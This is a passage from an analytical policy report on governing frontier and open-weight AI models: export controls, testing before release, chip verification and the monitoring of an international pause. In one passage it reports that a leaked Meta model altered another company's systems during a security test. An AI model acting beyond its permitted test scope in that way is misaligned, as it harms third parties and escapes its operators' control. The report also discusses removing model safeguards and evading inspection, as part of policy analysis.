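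At those meetings, on August 4, officials showed companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that could threaten national security. Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to review such a model. The framework excludes open-weight models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might include open-weight models later.

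The public can't check these accounts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework by September 10. Under the June executive order, the benchmark that determines which models are covered is classified, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

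MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example of what the exclusion can lead to. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The framework would not cover 1.2, even though Meta could not withdraw it after release, as it could the closed version.

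Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss-120b. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, which isn't very convincing because the developer of a closed model can notice and respond.

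### Prosecuting misuse

Criminal law already covers the worst uses of released models. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize cases of people using AI to break into computers or commit fraud, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order relies on existing laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors have to show that a break-in took place and who was behind it, but not which model was used. These laws also place no burden on people who use the models honestly.

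But the police usually start investigating only after a victim has noticed the damage, and many ransomware gangs live in countries that won't extradite them. The law on computer break-ins also generally requires intent, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent attacks a system that its user never told it to touch.

### A hosting ban in three cases

MacCarthy believes a ban on hosting dangerous open-weight models would stop most people from using them. To use one, they need a site like Hugging Face or the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches all of these. He compares the claim that only criminals would ignore the ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter, who thinks weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".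 The gun comparison has a weakness, since guns can't be copied for free, but whether MacCarthy or Peng is right depends on the user.

A large American bank would obey the ban because it has auditors, regulators and employees who might report it, and because it wants new versions and technical support. MacCarthy is therefore right about the bank, but so is Peng, because the bank had no plans to use the model for an attack. The ban would also raise the bank's costs. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, according to People's Daily Online, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A bank that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay $200,000 instead of about $40,000, or about $1.9 million more a year. It could reduce that difference by choosing a cheaper American model. The ban would also give it some protection if the Chinese model turned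 out to contain a hidden flaw.

A ban would inconvenience a criminal group without stopping it. The group would lose the cheapest option, a hosting service that runs a big model for a few dollars per attack. It would have to get a copy elsewhere and rent its own servers, which is still affordable for a weekend. Checks by cloud companies could help here. If they had a 20% chance each day of noticing the group and closing its account, the group would have a 64% chance of finishing a two-day job, but only about a 0.1% chance of running undisturbed for 30 days. It could open new accounts, but each one takes time and leaves evidence. A group that only wants convincing fraudulent emails can use a small model on a laptop, which no cloud company would see.

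Peng is right about foreign governments with their own data centres, which can keep copies of the models and run them where American courts have no power. The Chinese government could also go directly to developers in its own country, perhaps even for models they haven't published. Poorer governments may depend on rented chips, so cloud restrictions could slow them down. Prosecution has little effect on foreign governments. The United States has charged many foreign intelligence officers with hacking, but few have stood trial.

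A ban therefore makes most sense if the government is worried about flaws in the models its own companies use. It makes some sense against amateurs and badly organised criminals, and almost none against foreign spies. MacCarthy himself says the real enforcement problem is facilities and companies outside the United States, and that only cooperation with other countries, especially China, can solve it.

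### Repairing software before open-weight models catch up

Governments can also prepare for attacks they can't prevent, and the frontier lag gives them a few months to do it. For that time to be useful, defenders need early access to the best closed models, programmers need to write fixes, and users need to install them, which is often the slowest step.

Suppose 10 million computers run a program with a serious flaw, a fix is available immediately, and open-weight models catch up after five months. If half of the remaining computers get the fix each month, about 310,000 will still be exposed by then. If it takes six months for half of them to get it, 5.6 million will be. In the slower case, delaying open-weight models by another month would protect only about 600,000 more computers, so faster installation would help far more.

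Governments have some influence over whether security flaws get fixed. Since 2021 CISA has required US civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, usually within weeks. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to supply security updates for most connected products, generally for at least five years. Neither rule helps with a machine whose maker has gone out of business.

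Repairs also create a risk, because attackers can work backwards from them to the flaws they fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Users who update late may therefore be in more danger after a repair comes out than before. A closed model that finds thousands of flaws in a month can also easily overwhelm the few volunteers who maintain a piece of free software. And developers are unlikely to choose small hospitals and water companies as partners for early access.

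### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The answer may have been wrong, and a person would still need laboratory skill, equipment and materials, including synthetic DNA. The companies that make this DNA to researchers' specified sequences can check orders, whatever software a customer used to plan them.

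A gene synthesis company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, staff look at who the customer is and why they want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. A government can require every supplier to screen, or tell publicly funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do.

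The software can miss a dangerous sequence unlike anything in its database. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers improved them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work, but the researchers tested sequences of a kind they already knew to look for.

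Customers can also go to a supplier that doesn't screen, perhaps in another country, and suppliers generally don't see each other's orders. Some laboratories have their own machines for making short pieces of DNA. Screening doesn't stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory's freezer. It is still worth having because it works equally well against users of released, closed and stolen models.

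### Limiting the damage

Some attacks will succeed anyway, but preparation can make them less harmful. A hospital that keeps recent backups off its network can restore its systems without paying a ransom. A water company whose staff can work the pumps by hand can keep supplying water during a cyberattack. A bank that phones customers on a known number before making large transfers can stop a fraud that began with a convincing email. For biological threats, governments can test wastewater for new diseases, improve ventilation in public buildings and keep vaccine factories ready to switch to a different vaccine.

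None of this requires finding copies of a model, and nearly all of it also helps against accidents and ordinary criminals. The main obstacle is cost. A hospital pays for backups every year and in most years doesn't need them, so organisations with little money, which often have the oldest equipment, tend to postpone the work. A government can pay for some of it or make it compulsory, but replacing old systems takes years, while the frontier lag is a few months.

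Resilience also protects less against some harms than others. Waste-water testing finds a disease only after people have caught it, and a new vaccine takes months even if everything goes well. Backups don't help when a gang threatens to publish patients' records instead of locking them.

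## How far can control of chips and releases limit future models?

Hospitals and water companies need years to replace old systems, so they would benefit if new open-weight models arrived more slowly. Governments can't stop people from copying a finished model, but they can restrict the chips developers need to train the next one and set conditions developers must meet before publishing its weights.

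### Why training is easier to control than copying

Copying Kimi K3 leaves almost no trace, but training its successor takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Each chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, so a cluster of 100,000 uses about 150 megawatts, as much as 125,000 American homes. The cluster's owner can't hide that demand from the electricity company, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. Satellite images can't show what the chips are calculating, so a treaty on training would also need inspections.

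Developers also have to keep buying or renting chips as models grow and old hardware falls behind. A government that controls the supply gets a new chance to restrict access with each generation.

### From chipmaking equipment to rented computing

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with control |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron, ASML | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
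| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, and China for Huawei |
| Chip manufacturing | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States through its technology |
| Rented computing | Many companies in many countries | The host country, and the United States through chip licences |

The chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers at its first stage, chipmaking equipment. The United States accounts for 41% of the value added in that equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which the Netherlands has kept out of China since 2019. For other equipment, allied rules have often been looser than American ones, so foreign companies have sold China what American companies could not.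 The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt similar restrictions.

American companies also dominate chip design. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. The United States can still restrict their sale because its export law covers some chips made abroad with American technology.

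American controls on selling chips to China have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, the government stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging each application separately, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough chips and that a laboratory in the United States had tested every shipment. They also had to name any remote users in China.

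### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Rented computing was the biggest gap in these controls. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally use them in a data centre in Malaysia, because the Commerce Department had not treated remote use as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. The rule, issued by the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Officials judge applications case by case, so the rule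 isn't a complete ban.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The United States can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without permission, but it can threaten to cut off the supply of chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

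"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across sites networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

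With 760 chips, a company could run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at once or train a model like gpt-oss-120b in about four months. But a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on weights, would take those 760 chips more than ten years at the speed per chip assumed earlier for a cluster of 30,000. The threshold is well placed if the aim is to restrict the training of leading models while leaving most ordinary use alone.

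Customers can still evade the rule by hiding behind a front company, because suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the Chinese customer. In export law, "knowledge" includes ignoring obvious warning signs. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Those systems can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so somebody would have to check that a company claiming the exemption was not also using its chips to train a language model.

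Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That has not happened yet, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

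Suppose each major Moonshot release is two months behind the best closed model, and the lag then grows by one month each month until the next release. With six months between releases, the lag varies between two and eight months and averages five. With a year between them, it averages eight. Other developers would release some models in between, though Chinese competitors face the same rule. The estimate also assumes Moonshot's models would be just as good when they came out.

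The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, since a company that wants licences benefits if the rule looks harmful. But there are other signs that Chinese customers are leaving. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace them. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip also fell by 7% between the end of October and late November.

### Khawam's chokepoints

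Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If that is right, governments have to act before a model is published, and some of the stages before publication are more promising than others.

A good chokepoint has few suppliers and leaves customers no alternative. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met only the first condition. Anthropic was the sole supplier and obeyed within hours, but many customers could switch to GLM-5.2. Advanced chips are a better chokepoint because no Chinese company can yet match Nvidia's in both quantity and quality. Rented computing has far too many suppliers to be a chokepoint by itself, but nearly all of them depend on American chips, so the November rule reaches them through those chips.

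Chip controls affect open and closed models alike. They slow Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max as much as Moonshot's open Kimi, and they don't stop Amazon from publishing the successor to Ergo. The November rule formally removed model weights from the US export control list. A government that is worried about the publication of models has to regulate their release.

### Testing before publication

The release of weights is a good point of control in one respect, because only a few companies can train a leading model and each has to decide whether to publish it. But only a developer's own government can easily give it orders. The United States has no direct power over Moonshot's decision, and the US voluntary testing framework excludes open-weight models.

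A useful test has to measure what an attacker could do with the model once its refusals are removed and it has good software tools. Testers would set it dangerous tasks and compare the results with those of models anyone can already download. Keeping the new model closed achieves little if it adds almost nothing to what those models can do.

A rule that compares new models with existing ones can let capability rise a long way in small steps. If it allows publication of any model that scores no more than five points above the best existing open-weight model on a hacking test, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the top score by 50 points. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but it would have to be revised as defences improved.

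Tests can also miss abilities that appear later. A model that passes could become dangerous six months later, when somebody writes a better harness, as the company in Prague did, and nobody can withdraw it. Testers therefore need to leave a margin, but nobody knows how large it should be.

### Staged release

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot already does this for short periods. It hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and planned an interval of 11 days for Kimi K3. That was long enough for British and American officials to test K3, but too short for anyone to repair much software. An interval of three to six months would be much more useful to defenders, though the developer would lose some of the attention it hopes to get by publishing.

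OpenAI tried a longer delay in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce false news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, before the full release, two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A developer can delay the spread of an ability only until somebody else publishes it. Few people could afford to copy a leading model today, so a delay would probably last longer if the few leading companies agreed to it.

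### Removing dangerous material from training data

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would have fewer dangerous abilities for users to unlock. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The lower score was still well above the 33% that the model's predecessor had scored.

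Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the model was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Finding and fixing a fault in a program requires most of the knowledge needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to sell a good programming model. The two scores also don't show how long the reduction lasts. Descriptions of cyberattacks are easy to find online, so a user could fine-tune the model on them and perhaps recover some of the lost points.

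Data removal may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than ordinary safeguards survive. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who had the right documents. The models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may work out more of what is missing.

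Moonshot's decision is also encouraging because a leading Chinese developer accepted a lower score to make its model safer, without a treaty requiring it to. In December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on a widely used index. Such a rule may require a small enough sacrifice for other companies to accept it.

### Distillation

Developers can partly get around limits on chips by buying some of the results of another company's computing. China's growing use of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could therefore undercut the chip controls, according to the Reuters report *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

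The answers needed to distill a model are very cheap. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its models collected about 16 million exchanges. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $640,000 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. That is well under 1% of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. A company that distills still has to train a large model of its own on the answers, so distillation reduces its need for chips but doesn't remove it.

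To limit distillation, developers of closed models look for groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk, and close them. They also check customers' identities more strictly and tell each other about suspicious patterns. Some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full text is especially useful for training a student model. These measures cannot stop distillation completely, since an honest customer may also ask thousands of difficult questions and share the answers.

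The countermeasures seem to be working to some extent. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one person told The Business Times. The same person said the new chip rule could delay the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, until early 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account, and flagship models are often late for ordinary technical reasons.

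Restrictions on chips and on distillation strengthen each other. Distillation reduces the number of chips a company needs, so a company denied one has more need of the other. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as suddenly facing both restrictions.

### Smuggling, efficient training and Chinese chips

Restricted chips reach China in large numbers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research company SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that is about a million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. This suggests that enforcement has been poor. American officials can't track individual chips at scale, according to American Action Forum. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require better tracking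 and make chip companies report suspected misuse.

Smuggling has not made up for the chip controls, and China still has far less computing power than the United States. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners, who can't easily combine them into one cluster, and they come without the manufacturer's support. Moonshot's worry about losing its overseas data centres also suggests that it couldn't easily replace them with smuggled chips.

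More efficient training is harder to control because it breaks no rules. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. American developers can copy such methods and apply them to far more chips, so efficiency doesn't necessarily close the gap between the United States and China. But it makes a given level of ability cheaper to reach every year.

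In a 2024 study of language models, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take about 760 in three and a half years. A company could then train it in a foreign data centre without reaching the November rule's threshold. If AI is now speeding up research into more efficient training, the threshold may become ineffective sooner. Governments could lower it, but they would then restrict more and more ordinary business.

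Chinese companies are also making their own AI chips. Huawei has a small but growing share of the world's capacity, and developers can use its chips to run finished models while saving their Nvidia chips for training. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have trouble making advanced chips in large numbers, though they may eventually solve that problem. American Action Forum compares the controls with Western restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc without stopping it, and concludes that governments should expect the same from chip controls.

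### Do chip controls make an agreement less likely?

China might refuse to cooperate on AI safety with a country that is trying to hold it back, as its ministries' response to Amodei's essay suggested. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the day after the United States announced the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally. China has strong countermeasures available because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need.

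Supporters can reply that the controls give China a reason to bargain. Chinese developers badly want more computing power, and the United States could offer it in exchange for tests before release or inspections of large data centres. Without the controls, it would have much less to offer. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week, and the meeting produced the pledge on military AI, so the rule evidently did not end the talks.

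The record supports the reply only modestly. The United States has restricted advanced chips since October 2022, and China has accepted no limit on training or publishing models in return. But Washington has not clearly offered such an exchange. When it relaxed its policy on the H200 in January, the published conditions covered supply, chip testing and who would use the chips, but included no limits on Chinese models.

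China would also have to believe that the United States would lift the controls, which is difficult if American officials describe them as a permanent way to stay ahead. But the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He is well placed to link the rule to the dialogue if Trump wants him to.

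A US offer to exchange chips for limits on future models will be worth less as Huawei's chips improve and training becomes more efficient. The United States is therefore in a stronger bargaining position now than it is likely to be in five years.

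## What would a verified agreement require, and how long could it last?

If the United States offered China chips in exchange for limits on future models, each country would want to check that the other was complying. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would allow such checks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign such a treaty. The treaty is much stricter than a simple slowdown, but a milder agreement would need many of the same checks.

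### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty would limit the compute used to train a model, with a tighter limit for further training of models that already exist:

| Calculations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | A week to two years |
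| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10²³, on an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |

The upper limit, 10²⁴ calculations, is a hundredth of the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on weights. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train gpt-oss-120b, so it could not legally train that model again under the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

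Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Governments would register the location, type and number of these chips, update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

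The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council. If the council suspected a violation, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But both members would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, although doing so would alert the other country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this provision, is stricter, because blocking an inspection requires a three-quarters majority of its council.

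The council could punish a violation with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country, but an attack by the United States or China on the other's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. The more believable penalty for either country is that the other would resume its own development.

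### Existing models and published research

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights. They think governments can stop large modifications, so they propose the limit of 10²³ calculations for existing models. This would be hard to enforce against small groups, because 16 H100s outside a declared facility can reach the limit in 73 days.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, allows training across many small sites or improves AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish such work. Papers already published would remain available, as would model weights already released.

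The ban is there because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 16 H100s two years would take them 81 days in two years' time. A treaty that limited only compute would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these necessary. The restrictions would be hard to adopt in the United States, where the government would have to defend a ban on scientific papers under the First Amendment.

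### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to check that known chips were doing only what their owners declared, and look for undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A state could spread a secret training run over many small sites, but nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories.

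Inspectors would compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared numbers, then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes another check, in which officials ask an owner at short notice to return particular chips, which an owner who had secretly sold them could not do.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register sites with more than 10,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, on the first day and those with more than 1,000 within ten days. Sites with more than 100 would take 100 days, and the remaining covered sites up to two years. Satellites can spot the largest sites, and electricity records help too. Inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data centre, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. A group of fewer than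 100 chips could fit in an ordinary building and would be much harder to find. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because official sales records do not show where they went.

On-site inspection is the most widely accepted of these methods. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use now. But inspections need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Between monthly inspections, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in about three hours, or complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in 12 days.

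### Checking declared work

Inspectors could check a data centre's work between visits by asking its operator to account for every hour of chip time. This would take four steps:

1. The operator records what the chips do and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model at intervals.
2. Inspectors' equipment records a time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the building. The operator must later show that the declared work matches it.
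3. Inspectors choose random pieces of the declared work and run them again on computers that both countries trust.
4. They add up the confirmed chip time and check that too little remains for an illegal training run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second step. Because a fingerprint does not reveal the data behind it, inspectors can keep a record of all data entering and leaving a cluster without reading it. The method does not help find undeclared data centres.

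Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 2% of them. Those 2,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit in about six days. If 2% of the operator's records are false as a result, inspectors who rerun 200 random pieces of work have a 98% chance of picking at least one false piece (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). A small sample is therefore enough, but inspectors must also recognise that the record is false. This could be difficult because AI calculations don't always give exactly the same result twice, and a clever operator might invent work that produces plausible results. The two countries would also have to build computers that each was confident the other hadn't tampered with.

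Power sensors could independently check declared workloads, because training a model draws power in a different pattern from serving customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electrical current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Researchers have also published recordings in which they hid training inside declared work for customers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought simple power readings would probably not be enough to catch a well-resourced state.

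They were more optimistic about slow network connections. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The group could still send text to users, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run, because training would require the chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody added a faster cable.

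### Building safeguards into chips

AI chips could also help enforce a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor attached to each chip, which could record the chip's work or block forbidden uses. A sealed case would disable the device if someone tried to open it.

The United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. To address this, each could build its own version of the second processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they tested one in every 1,000 devices and a factory had altered 1,000 of them, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device.

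In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought safeguards that could resist a capable state would more likely take two to five years. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors or switch off the chips they could not check.

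### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. If 500 people each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. With 50 people, it would be 22%. A government would choose the most loyal people, so the real chances could be lower.

The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer them and their families asylum in other member countries. American and Chinese officials could also interview AI researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so monitoring them seems practical, though it would seriously intrude on their lives. Each country's intelligence agencies would continue their own searches, and the treaty would forbid either side to hide facilities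 from the other's satellites.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from sales records | Mostly available | Smuggled and older chips |
| On-site inspection | Available | Needs many staff and can expose secrets |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs more research | Both sides must trust the computers |
| Network and power sensors | Prototypes and early research | Untested against a determined state |
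| Safeguards in chips | Probably two to five years away | Hidden flaws and unprotected older chips |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Available | Small, loyal teams may stay silent |

People who work on verification disagree about how much can be verified today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to staff, hardware and records could already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that a state could probably get around the technical methods until there is substantially more research and testing, and that it is unclear how well whistleblowers and interviews would work.

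AI Frontiers is probably right about a big data centre that inspectors can enter every day, because the owner would have to deceive people who could look at anything. The same confidence is harder to justify for a secret site. A first agreement could therefore start with the largest declared data centres while engineers developed the other methods.

### How quickly could a cheating country catch up?

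Inspectors have to find a violation while there is still time to respond. If one country secretly breaks a pause, the response window is the time another country has to act before the breach becomes decisive. Gan models how this window changes when a leader and a follower pause AI development together.

If the follower cheats, it advances each month through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. At 10%, it would close 10 points of a 100-point gap but only 2 points of a 20-point gap. The follower therefore slows down as it gets closer, and needs longer to catch a halted leader than its original lag suggests.

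In the simplest version, the follower's research adds a fixed amount a each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, and the gap at the start is G. The follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the pause, it was G/(a + δG) months behind. With δ = 0.133 and diffusion initially 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research (δG/a = 3.9), the follower was six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up.

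The 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, then worked out how much diffusion they implied. In the full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

The response window gets shorter during the pause because the two countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even if nobody has trained a better model in the meantime. An inspection system that always finds violations within ten months would be good enough at first but too slow a year later.

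### The price of monitoring

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats and the other keeps the pause, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma.

With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time gets a payoff of only 1, because the other resumes development. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. A higher chance makes cheating worth less than keeping the pause, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat.

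But a shorter window requires more intensive inspections to reach that 32%. If inspectors would find an ongoing violation m times a month on average, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so halving the window doubles the m they need. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, its gain from a joint pause compared with a race.

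| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window drops below 6.9 months and the payoff after monitoring falls below 1, so both countries would do better to race. Even before then, mutual racing is an equilibrium, so the countries could still fail to cooperate.

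A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, but it wouldn't reassure a government that feared its rival might cheat anyway, since 68% of attempts would succeed. If both governments insisted on a 90% chance of finding a violation in time, monitoring would cost each of them about 5.2 at the start of the pause by Gan's formula, more than three times what either would pay. The cost would have to fall by about 70% before they could agree.

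### What would make an agreement last longer?

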